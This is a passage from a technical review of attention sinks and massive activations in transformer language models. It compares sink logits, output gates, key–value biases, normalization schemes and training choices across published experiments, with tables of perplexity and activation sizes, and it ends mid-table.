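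The sink logit replaced the natural sink. At 350 million parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 11.1% to 0.7%, and 53% of all attention went to the sink logit instead of any token. In the standard model, the first token's value vectors were only 0.36 times as long as those of later tokens, but with the sink logit their length was normal. Wang's comparison covers attention, value vectors and loss, but not the size of the hidden states.

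### The sink logit in gpt-oss

The best-known models with sink logits are gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward parameters for each token. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every head has "a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax", which lets the head pay no attention to any token. With 64 heads per layer, this adds 1,536 numbers to the 24-layer gpt-oss-20b and 2,304 to the 36-layer gpt-oss-120b. Half of the layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and the rest attend to the whole text.

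*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) says the sink logit in gpt-oss was reported to improve training stability. OpenAI doesn't claim this in its description of the architecture, and doesn't compare the models there with versions that lack the sink logit. The larger gpt-oss model comes close to OpenAI's o4-mini on several benchmarks, so a sink logit is compatible with strong performance, but how much it contributes is unknown.

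Wang measured attention in gpt-oss-20b on texts of 1,024 tokens. On average, 48% of the attention went to no token in the layers with a short window, compared with 34% in the layers that attend to the whole text. The average $b$ per layer ranged from 1.1 to 4.1, which is equivalent to replacing Miller's 1 with a number between 3 and 60. It was larger in the layers that attend to the whole text, which is consistent with the calculation for context length.

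gpt-oss-20b uses sink logits but still has massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through the model and found a largest activation of 43,008. That is about 7,200 times the median in the same token's hidden state (5.94), so it easily meets both criteria. The activations also rise sharply and then stay high over many layers, as in LLaMA2-7B. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, reached only 1,512, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that sink logits make activations larger.

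In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite. They plotted the hidden states of gpt-oss, averaged over all layers, and found no extreme values at real tokens, only some dimensions that were consistently large across most tokens. They attribute this to the sink logit. Averaging over layers doesn't explain the disagreement, because a value that stays near 43,000 over many layers would still have a huge average. They may have used the larger model or different inputs.

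The evidence for massive activations is stronger, since Chen, Tian and colleagues give the values and another group also found them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes massive activations and attention sinks at the BOS token in gpt-oss-20b. The sinks are strongest in the middle layers and appear and disappear from one layer to the next, probably because later tokens can't see the BOS token in layers with a short attention window.

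The same paper suggests that the massive activations persist because the sink logit has no value vector, so the model may still store its constants in the BOS token.

Some of Wang's measurements fit this idea. In six of the layers that attend to the whole text, the first token still received 9% to 17% of the attention that went to real tokens. Its value vectors there were 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as typical ones, whereas they would need to be short for a head to use the token to do nothing. Wang concludes that these heads use the first token as content. But if that token has massive activations, normalization makes its value vectors nearly the same in every text, and the heads would be adding a constant. Measuring how much those vectors vary between texts would distinguish the two explanations.

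In the small models of Gu and colleagues, a key bias prevented massive activations although its value was zero, which counts against the missing value as the explanation. The sink logit's fixed score may matter instead, since a key bias has a score that depends on the query. But neither difference can explain why massive activations formed in Owen and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model, which had a full key–value bias.

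## Does an output gate work better than a bias?

An output gate probably works better than a bias, at least for preventing massive activations. Output gates have greatly reduced the largest activations in models with up to 15 billion parameters, while a key–value bias alone failed to prevent them in a model with one billion. The gated models also predict text at least as well as standard ones, and usually slightly better. This improvement probably doesn't come mainly from removing massive activations, because a gate that leaves them almost intact gives about half of it. No published study appears to compare an output gate and a key–value bias in the same large model.

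### How a gate lets a head do nothing

An output gate scales down whatever a head has gathered from the text. If $y_i$ is the head's output for token $i$ and $x_i$ is that token's normalized hidden state, the gated output is

$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i \odot \sigma(x_i W)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1.

The attention weights still sum to one, but the head no longer has to add much to the hidden state. Suppose it can attend only to three irrelevant tokens, with a third of the weight on each. If $x_i W$ is −4, the gate is 0.018, and the head passes on 1.8% of the average of their values. If $x_i W$ is 3, it passes on 95%. The head can therefore add almost nothing even when no token has a special key or a small value, which makes such a token less useful during training. The gate also works the same way for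 three tokens as for 100,000, unlike a sink logit, whose share of the attention shrinks as the text gets longer.

A gate can't add a constant, and it also lacks some information that a key bias has. A key bias competes with the text tokens in the softmax, so its share of the attention falls automatically when one of them scores well. The gate is computed only from the current token's hidden state. For example, a head that looks for an earlier copy of the current word can put most of its attention on a key bias when there is no copy. If the head has a gate instead, and the gate opens when there is no copy, the head passes on irrelevant values. The hidden state may already contain some information from earlier layers about whether a copy exists, but a sink could still be useful to a gated head.

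Researchers used gates on attention in 2023 to reduce outliers in BERT and in vision transformers. The large tests in language models came later.

### Where to put the gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, of which each token uses 2.54 billion, on 400 billion tokens. They placed gates at five points in the attention block: the queries, keys, values, head outputs, and the output of the linear layer that combines the heads.

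An elementwise gate has a separate factor for each number in a head's output, 128 per head in these models, while a headwise gate has one for the whole head. Since any gate adds parameters, the researchers also enlarged the standard model in three ways. The table gives perplexity averaged over test sets that include English, Chinese, code, mathematics, law and literature.

| Change to the standard model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | HellaSwag |
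| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 | 73.1 |
| 8 key–value heads instead of 4 | 50 million | 5.979 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5 | 73.6 |
| 4 more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.8 | 73.2 |
| Gate on queries | 201 million | 5.981 | 58.7 | 73.0 |
| Gate on keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.2 | 72.9 |
| Gate on values | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.2 | 74.4 |
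| Elementwise gate on head outputs | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8 | 74.6 |
| Headwise gate on head outputs | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1 | 74.5 |
| Gate after the combining layer | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.4 | 73.3 |

The elementwise gate on the head outputs lowered perplexity by 0.265, more than three times as much as any of the enlarged models did. The headwise gate achieved 88% of that reduction while adding less than 1% as many parameters as the elementwise gate. Extra capacity therefore can't explain much of the benefit. The gates added less than 2% to the running time.

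The MMLU score rose by 2.0 points with the elementwise gate. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions, so this gain is more than three times the standard error of the difference. The score on GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 school math problems, rose from 52.9% to 55.3%, a gain close to the sampling error. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the gated model scored 62.2%, above the standard model's 60.3% but below the 63.2% of the model with four more experts. Qiu and colleagues report one result per design, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

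### Which gates remove massive activations

The next table shows activation sizes and first-token attention for some of these models. The activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers. "First-token attention" is the average share of attention that goes to the first token.

| Gate | Average gate value | Largest activation | First-token attention | Perplexity |
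| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Head outputs, elementwise | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Head outputs, headwise | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Head outputs, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Values, elementwise | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Head outputs, same for every input | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Head outputs, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

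The two gates at the top nearly eliminated the attention sink and cut the largest activation by more than 90%. Without the medians, we can't check whether the remaining values meet the formal definition of a massive activation. But they grew gradually from layer to layer, whereas activations in the standard model jumped at the sixth layer's feed-forward block.

A gate worked well only if it could close, differed between heads, and depended on the query token. The gate in the last row uses $0.5 + 0.5\,\sigma(x_i W)$, so a head always passes on at least half of its output. This gate left both the activations and the sink close to the standard model's.

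Qiu and colleagues also compared the average magnitude of the attention outputs. In the gated model, it was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after, close to the standard model's level. This suggests that the sink shrinks the outputs in the standard model and that the gate does so in the gated model.

Shangwen Sun et al. found the same pattern in their seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models.

| Gate on the head outputs | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
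| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| From hidden state, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| From hidden state, per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| From hidden state, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Same for every input, per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Same for every input, per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| From position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| From the token's initial embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

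The gate in the last row depends only on the current token, not on the tokens before it, and it hardly helped. A gate has to respond to the context to replace a sink. Shangwen Sun et al. regard the sink as an implicit gate because of these results.

After training, a static gate multiplies each channel by a constant that doesn't depend on the input. The combining layer could do the same by rescaling its own weights, so the gate doesn't let the model compute anything that the standard model can't. Yet static gates roughly halved the largest activation in both studies, from 1,053 to 471 and from 3,818 to about 1,900. Perhaps the size of massive activations depends partly on how training proceeds, in line with the gradient account, and not only on what the heads need to compute.

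### Scaling or adding

A key–value bias adds a vector to a head's output and scales down what the head took from the text. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by training five GPT-2 models. In the formulas, $u_i$ is the ordinary output for token $i$, $v'$ is a learned vector, $p_i$ is the share of attention that a learned key would take, and $S(x_i)$ is a learned scaling factor.

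| Design | Output for token $i$ | What it supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | $u_i$ | Neither |
| Fixed bias | $u_i + v'$ | A constant |
| Context-dependent bias | $u_i + p_i v'$ | A vector with a varying weight |
| Key–value bias | $(1-p_i)\,u_i + p_i v'$ | A weighted vector and scaling |
| Scaling factor | $S(x_i)\,u_i$ | Scaling only |

The third design adds to the earlier experiments by testing whether heads need a constant whose weight depends on the context, which a plain added vector can't provide. An and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as context-dependent scaling factors, not as biases of either kind. They also report that changing the model's design to remove the outliers made training converge faster and improved compression.

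Their earlier measurements of LLaMA2-7B supported the same conclusion. The tokens with massive activations received from 20% to 95% of a head's attention, depending on the head and token, so their effect was far from constant. These tokens also have small value vectors, so it would be strange to use them to add something to the attention output.

The results for the output gate and for Gu and colleagues' key bias support this conclusion, since neither can add a constant. But a scaling factor may not be enough in every design. A key–value bias also supplies scaling, and Owen and colleagues still found massive activations in their one-billion-parameter model that used one.

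### Gates that leave the sink in place

*Abstention and Noise Filtering*, the 2026 paper in which Wang tested sink logits, seems to contradict the results above. Its models with a gate and no sink logit still had attention sinks. At 124 million parameters, the first token received 6.0% of attention in the standard model, 3.7% and 7.1% with two kinds of gate, and 0.5% with the sink logit.

The main reason is that Wang gated the values and not the head outputs. Each token $j$ gets one factor $g_j$ per head, computed from its own value vector $v_j$:

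- The norm gate uses the vector's length, $g_j = \sigma\left(8\left(\lVert v_j\rVert/\sqrt{d} - \tau\right)\right)$, where the head learns the threshold $\tau$.
- The projection gate uses its direction as well, $g_j = \sigma(w \cdot v_j + b)$, where the head learns $w$ and $b$.

Both gates start almost fully open, at about 0.98. The token that is doing the attending has no influence on $g_j$, so a value is either available to all later tokens or shut off from all of them. Wang shows that the head's output is then an average of the values multiplied by a single factor:

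$$\text{out}_i = Z_i\,\bar{v}_i, \qquad Z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, g_j$$

Here $\bar{v}_i$ is the average of the values with weights proportional to $a_{ij} g_j$, so tokens with nearly closed gates contribute less. The factor $Z_i$ acts as an output gate, but it is small only if token $i$ attends mostly to tokens whose gates are closed.

Suppose the first token has a gate of 0.01 and every other token has a gate of 1. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, $Z_i$ is 0.109, and the head adds little. If it puts 5% there, $Z_i$ is 0.95. The head still has to move its attention to the first token to keep its output small, so a value gate makes that token a better sink but doesn't remove the need for one.

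The measurements fit this. In the standard model, the first token's value vectors were 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. With the projection gate, they were 1.16 times as long, and the gate suppressed them instead.

Qiu and colleagues found the same thing when they gated the values. The first token still received 29.7% of attention, compared with 4.8% when they gated the head outputs. Wang didn't train a model with an output gate. Wang also doesn't report the size of the hidden states, so we can't tell whether Wang's models had massive activations.

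An output gate doesn't remove every sink. Kim and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models with an end-of-text marker between documents, then inserted the marker at four positions in test texts. The marker received 18% to 24% of the attention without a gate and 4% to 9% with one. In the gated model, it was still the strongest sink in 71% to 99% of cases, depending on its position. Such a marker may be more useful as a sink than an ordinary first token because it shows that the text before it belongs to a different document.

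### A gate and a sink logit together

Wang also trained models with a gate and a sink logit together, using the same paired runs as for the sink logit alone. The table shows how much each change lowered the validation loss, with standard errors. All the models follow the GPT-2 design.

| Change | 10 million | 50 million | 124 million | 350 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sink logit | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
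| Norm gate | 0.0037 ± 0.0026 | 0.0069 ± 0.0008 | 0.0059 ± 0.0012 | – |
| Projection gate | 0.0113 ± 0.0029 | 0.0094 ± 0.0011 | 0.0091 ± 0.0011 | – |
| Sink logit and norm gate | 0.0177 ± 0.0037 | 0.0106 ± 0.0015 | 0.0087 ± 0.0021 | 0.0187 ± 0.0060 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 0.0221 ± 0.0029 | 0.0133 ± 0.0018 | 0.0106 ± 0.0022 | 0.0193 ± 0.0057 |

Neither approach is clearly better on its own. The sink logit had a lower loss than the projection gate at 10 million parameters and a higher loss at 50 million and 124 million, but only the difference at 50 million is more than twice its standard error. Combining the two gave the lowest average loss at every size, and a lower loss than the sink logit alone in every pair of runs.

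Wang explains this by distinguishing a head's ability to do nothing (abstention) from its ability to block an unhelpful value while using others (noise filtering). A sink logit provides only abstention, while a value gate provides filtering and a little of the effect of abstention. An output gate lets a head abstain, but it can't block one token's value and let another's through.

To test for filtering, Wang corrupted the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors by adding parts of value vectors from unrelated texts. Moderate noise raised the loss of the 124-million-parameter standard model by 0.110, but by only 0.021 with the sink logit and 0.042 with the norm gate. The sink logit protected the model by reducing attention to the corrupted values from 36% to 20%. With the norm gate, attention to them was higher than in the standard model, at 44%, so the gate must have blocked much of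 the noise. Twice as much noise made the vectors long enough to pass the gate, and the model with the norm gate then did worse than the standard one.

In normal text, the gates were most closed for newlines, periods, commas and words such as "the" and "and". Tokens like these often develop massive activations in larger models. On average, the norm gate passed 36% to 43% of these tokens' values, compared with 50% to 56% for words such as "not" and "will".

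### The gate and the gradients

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* offers another explanation of why output gates work, which builds on the gradient account. With an output gate, the gradient for the first token's value becomes

$$\nabla_{v_1} = \sum_i a_{i1}\,\left(\sigma(x_i W) \odot \delta_i\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gradient at the gated output for token $i$. Every factor in the gate is below 1, so the gate weakens what each later token sends back, even if attention to the first token stays the same. If massive activations are a response to concentrated gradients, there is then less for them to respond to.

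Kim and colleagues tested this in a one-billion-parameter gated model released by the Qwen team. They recomputed the first token's gradient without the gate, keeping the attention weights and the $\delta_i$ fixed. In every layer, the gradient was far smaller with the gate than without it. The largest activation anywhere in the model was 378, compared with 17,536 in its released ungated counterpart.

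This confirms that the gate weakens these gradients, but not that weaker gradients keep the activations small. The weakening follows directly from the formula and also applies to the gradients for every other token's value. Kim and colleagues limit their claim to fixed attention weights and fixed gradients at the output, but the gate changes both during training. For example, in their 2.8-billion-parameter models, gating reduced first-token attention from 14.7% to 1.1%, which alone would shrink the first token's gradient.

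The value gate is a better test because it leaves much of the sink in place. In Qiu and colleagues' model, it reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Chen and colleagues found a very similar result with V-scale, which also shrinks the sink's value and its gradients but keeps the sink. Both results fit the gradient account, but they also fit the idea that massive activations exist to make the sink's value small, since a value gate can do that directly. Chen and colleagues' other experiment, which changed only the gradients, is stronger evidence.

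The "spectral" part of the paper describes how the gate changes a head's outputs. If each row of a matrix holds the head's output for one token, a sink adds a multiple of the same vector to every row. This pattern can dominate the matrix, and the gate weakens it by shrinking the rows. Whether the gate weakens this pattern more than others depends on the measure. The gate kept 4.7% of the raw energy (the sum of squares) in the patterns most aligned with sinks and 4.4% in those least aligned. After Kim and colleagues standardized each feature dimension, it kept 74% and 95%, so it weakened the sink-aligned patterns more.

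### Does performance hold up in longer training?

Qiu and colleagues also trained dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. These models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The researchers narrowed the gated models' feed-forward blocks so that the gated and ungated models had the same number of parameters.

| Layers | Training tokens | Peak learning rate | Perplexity, no gate | Perplexity, elementwise gate |
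| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.499 | 7.404 |
| 28 | 3.5 trillion | 0.0045 | 6.180 | 6.130 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0080 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0080 | Training failed | 7.078 |

The longest run used 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 per parameter, far more than in any test of a key–value bias. The gate lowered perplexity by 0.8%, and all six downstream scores rose, including MMLU from 59.1% to 59.6%, HellaSwag from 68.0% to 68.8% and GSM8K from 69.1% to 70.2%. The largest rise was on HumanEval, from 34.2% to 37.8%, a difference of only six of the 164 programming problems. None of these gains is large compared with its sampling error, but there was no sign that the gate hurt performance.

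The gate helped most when training was difficult. In the 48-layer models, it lowered perplexity by 1.8% at the lowest learning rate and prevented the severe damage that the highest learning rate did to the standard model. It also nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the loss during the longest run.

This may explain why Shangwen Sun et al. found almost no gain. Their peak learning rate was 0.0003, and the standard model trained without trouble. Their perplexities of 10.1 and 10.0 are also rounded too coarsely to rule out a gain of about 1%. Kim and colleagues found a larger gain in a much smaller model, which had 410 million parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens. The gate lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 29.53 to 27.99 and raised its mean accuracy on eight tasks from 45.0% to 46.1%.

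Output gates are also used outside research experiments, in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025. As with the sink logit in gpt-oss, their use in a released model doesn't show how much they contribute.

### Where the improvement comes from

The evidence is mostly against the idea that models improve because they no longer have massive activations. The gate that never falls below 0.5 lowered perplexity by 0.126, almost half as much as the best gate, while the largest activation only fell from 1,053 to 892. Some other effect of gating must account for that reduction in perplexity.

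Qiu and colleagues attribute the gate's effect to non-linearity and to sparsity (most gate values are close to zero). In a standard head, one matrix turns hidden states into values and another maps the head's output back to the size of a hidden state. There is no non-linear step between them, so the two matrices act like a single one that can only use 128 dimensions. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions. A gate after the combining layer did nothing because it comes after both matrices.

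Other changes at the same point support part of this explanation:

| Change to the head outputs | Perplexity | Share of the best gate's improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elementwise gate | 5.761 | 100% |
| Add a non-linear function of the hidden state | 5.821 | 77% |
| Normalize each head's output with RMSNorm | 5.847 | 68% |
| Add a linear function of the hidden state | 5.882 | 54% |
| Apply SiLU | 5.975 | 19% |

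RMSNorm rescales each head's output to a standard size, so a head can't do nothing by producing a very small output. It still gave about two-thirds of the improvement, so letting heads do nothing can't be the only way to get most of the benefit.

But non-linearity doesn't explain everything either. Adding a linear function of the hidden state introduces no non-linearity, and it still gave 54% of the improvement. The gate that is the same for every input gave 41%. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so Qiu and colleagues can't be right to attribute that result to non-linearity. Some of the benefit may come from easier training, or these differences may partly be luck, since each variant was run only once.

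Large activations can also be reduced without a gate. One method is sandwich normalization, which normalizes the output of each block before adding it to the hidden state. In the 48-layer model, it eliminated massive activations and allowed the highest learning rate, but its perplexity of 7.407 was barely better than the standard model's 7.421 at a lower learning rate, and worse than the gated model's 7.288. Shangwen Sun et al. did see a small improvement from sandwich normalization, so its effect may depend on the model. Qiu and colleagues also tried clipping each block's output to between −100 and 100 before adding it to the hidden state. Training at the highest learning rate still failed, so large activations aren't the only cause of the instability.

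Strengthening the sink apparently helps a model as much as adding a gate that makes the sink unnecessary. Peng and colleagues tested two ways to strengthen the first-token sink without adding parameters. One stops training the model to predict the next token from the BOS token, which leaves that position free to serve as a sink. The other reserves some dimensions of the hidden state for the first token and the rest for all other tokens. Both methods beat the standard transformer and performed about as well as gated attention.

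## Can massive activations be removed without a bias or a gate?

Changing the normalization can remove massive activations without a bias or a gate. In a seven-billion-parameter model, it cut the largest activation from 3,818 to between 92 and 520 without raising perplexity, but the attention sinks remained. The lack of an explicit bias may therefore explain why heads rely on the first token, but it can't explain on its own why that token's hidden state contains such large values. Changing the normalization doesn't always work, however. Gemma 3 normalizes the output of every block and still has massive activations.

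### Normalizing what each block adds

Sandwich normalization limits what a block can add to the hidden state by putting a second RMSNorm after it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{RMSNorm}\left(F(\text{RMSNorm}(h))\right)$$

Before applying its learned scale, RMSNorm can't return a value above $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 64. To add 3,818 to one dimension in one step, a block would need a learned scale of about 60 in that dimension.

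Shangwen Sun et al. also tested a variant modeled on the OLMo models. It keeps the normalization after the block, but on the input side it normalizes only the queries and keys. A third model replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
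| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The activation of 520 may still act like a massive activation on a smaller scale. If the learned scales stay near 1 and the blocks' outputs are unrelated, ordinary values have a root mean square of about 4 after 16 blocks. A value of 520 would then make up 80% of the hidden state's squared length and dominate the normalized vector, while a value of 92 would make up 11%. The query-key variant is therefore better evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations.

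Shangwen Sun et al. conclude from this variant that massive activations mainly serve to influence the queries and keys. That doesn't quite follow, because the variant still normalizes queries and keys, so a massive activation could still make the first token's key constant. The variant instead changes the values, which heads now compute from the raw hidden state. A massive activation there would tend to produce a huge value vector, but a sink requires a small one. The result also fits the gradient account, because the values' gradients no longer pass through the input normalization, where large activations could weaken them.

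The perplexity of 9.8 is probably a real improvement. Shangwen Sun et al. tried five learning rates for the standard design, and none brought its perplexity below 10.0. *Peri-LN* (2025), which studies the same arrangement under another name, also reports a lower final loss than pre-norm. But the seven-billion-parameter models were trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter, and the comparison doesn't include downstream accuracy.

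*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as models that already use this arrangement, although OLMo 2 is closer to the query-key variant. OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations, as the experiment would predict, but Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do, possibly because nothing stops the learned scale after each block from growing.

The older post-norm design normalizes the hidden state after each residual addition. In Gu and colleagues' small models, it lowered the sink ratio only from 18.2% to 13.5%. Massive activations still formed, but only in the sum before each normalization, so they never reached the next block.

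### Why Dynamic Tanh gives conflicting results

With RMSNorm, one large value shrinks the other values and their gradients. Dynamic Tanh removes both of these proposed benefits of a massive activation at once, so we can't tell from the low value of 153 which one matters.

The model still used its first token as a sink, and more heads did so than in any other normalization variant. Shangwen Sun et al. say it does this through "alternative strategies" but don't identify them. They also don't report whether the first token's key and value stay the same from text to text. The sink ratio only measures where attention goes, so it can't show whether that attention acts as a bias.

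*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, a later paper by Qiu and colleagues on the Qwen team, found that Dynamic Tanh seriously harmed performance. In two-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens, it reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 73 but raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216, which corresponds to about 29% higher perplexity.

Differences in learning rate probably explain much of the conflict. The Qwen team's standard model trained at a peak rate of 0.0043. Its Dynamic Tanh model failed at 0.001 and trained only at 0.0005, so the two models differed in learning rate as well as design. Shangwen Sun et al. used 0.0003 for every normalization they tested. Dynamic Tanh may reduce performance only slightly at such a rate but substantially in a recipe that depends on a high one. Training the Qwen team's standard model at 0.0005 would show how much of the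 gap comes from the rate alone.

### Outliers as a means of rescaling

Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers serve to rescale the other values, since normalization shrinks those values when one is large. If the learned scale in the outlier's dimension is close to zero, the outlier itself has almost no direct effect.

They apply this idea to massive activations and to what they call residual sinks, which are dimensions with large values at nearly every token, like the outlier features described earlier. In a hybrid model with 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 was a residual sink, and its learned scale fell as low as 0.004 while most scales stayed near 1. The small scale nearly cancelled the large values, much as an attention sink's small value vector offsets its high attention weight.

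If this is right, suppressing outliers should hurt performance only if the model has no replacement for them. The table shows the two-billion-parameter models used to test this. Clipping caps the magnitude of every value in the hidden state.

| Change | Largest activation | Loss | Loss with an output gate as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| Clip at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
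| Clip at 10 | Training failed | – | 1.960 |
| Sigmoid in place of SiLU in the feed-forward block | 1,300 | 1.975 | 1.955 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 | 2.041 |

(The activation sizes are for the models without an output gate.)

These results fit the prediction. Clipping at 10 made the standard model's training fail but worsened the gated model's result by only 0.003. However, most of these differences are small, and Qiu and colleagues report one run of each. With the output gate alone, the largest activation was still 2,800, which they attribute to residual sinks.

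They then tried two substitutes for the role of massive activations in normalization. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm, so a modest activation can have the effect of a large one. Like a key–value bias, it moves a constant out of the hidden state and into a parameter. GatedNorm multiplies the normalized vector by a gate computed from that vector. Adding PreAffine to the gated model lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. GatedNorm lowered them to 430 and 1.951.

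In the hybrid model, GatedNorm raised the mean score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. Nearly 40% of that gain came from one math benchmark, where the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7.

Sandwich normalization doesn't contradict this account, because the model can still rescale through two normalizations per block. Dynamic Tanh removes this mechanism.

### Smaller heads and simpler feed-forward blocks

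Feed-forward blocks create massive activations, so another possible remedy is to replace those blocks. Shangwen Sun et al. tried three replacements in models with seven billion parameters, and separately shortened the queries, keys and values in each head.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Ungated GELU block | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
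| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Head vectors of length 32 instead of 128 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head vectors of length 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

None of these changes is a good remedy, because every one that greatly reduced the activations also raised perplexity. They are more useful as evidence that stronger sinks don't require larger activations, since the attention-only model had the highest sink ratio in the table but an activation only a sixth as large as the standard model's.

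Shorter head vectors reduced both. Shangwen Sun et al. suggest that the sink ratio fell because a short key leaves too little room to separate the sink from ordinary tokens. But heads with vectors of length 8 are also worse at ordinary attention, as the model's higher perplexity shows.

### Weight decay and the optimizer

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that stronger weight decay makes massive activations peak earlier and lower. The peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength.

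Weight decay can't plausibly remove massive activations at this rate. Reducing them from 3,818 to 100 would take a decay of about 146, or about 1,450 times the usual 0.1. In Gu and colleagues' small models, a decay of 5 raised the loss from 3.73 to 5.24. A decay of 0.5 raised the loss to 3.80 and the sink ratio from 18% to 41%.

McClendon and colleagues also tested which part of the hidden state weakens the gradients. Deleting the largest value reduced the sink token's root mean square by only about 5%. The gradient followed the root mean square when they deleted different large values, so many moderately large values could protect earlier layers as well as one massive value. For example, a value of about 60 in each of 4,096 dimensions gives the same root mean square as a single value of 3,818.

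This helps explain why the optimizer matters. Adam tends to produce large values in single dimensions, while optimizers without this tendency may let the model spread the same magnitude across many dimensions. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained with such an optimizer on a trillion tokens and avoided the usual outliers. Changing the optimizer may not be enough, though. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, the Muon optimizer alone didn't suppress outliers enough, but combining it with two other changes did.

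### Training only on later positions

Shangwen Sun et al. trained seven models that differed in which positions counted towards the loss. When early positions were excluded, the measured sinks mostly disappeared but the massive activations grew, which is the opposite of what happened with the changes in normalization.

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
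| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The last four rows appear to show massive activations with few sinks, but the sinks may have moved to later positions, which the short test texts would not reveal.

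Gu and colleagues saw a similar move on a small scale. When they excluded a short prefix from the loss, the sink could form on any token in it, and the massive activations formed on the same token. With a thousand or more positions excluded, the model has many more tokens it can use as sinks without harming a prediction. Attention maps on full-length texts would show whether the sink moved to one of them. Until someone publishes those maps, these runs are much weaker evidence of separation than the normalization experiments.

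### Attention weights that don't sum to one

Sigmoid attention removes the rule that forces heads to put their weight somewhere. Each token's weight depends only on its own score:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sigma(s_{ij})\, v_j$$

In sigmoid attention, a head can keep its output near zero by giving every token a low score. This gets harder in long texts because the weights add up, and Miller's extra 1 in the softmax denominator has the same problem. If a thousand tokens each score −2, their weights total about 119. To bring that total down to 0.1, each token would have to score about −9.2.

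Gu and colleagues trained models with and without this change. They also trained a version that divides the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again sum to one. To compare attention sinks, they rescaled the unnormalized weights to sum to one after training.

| Attention | Parameters | Sink ratio | Validation loss | Massive activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
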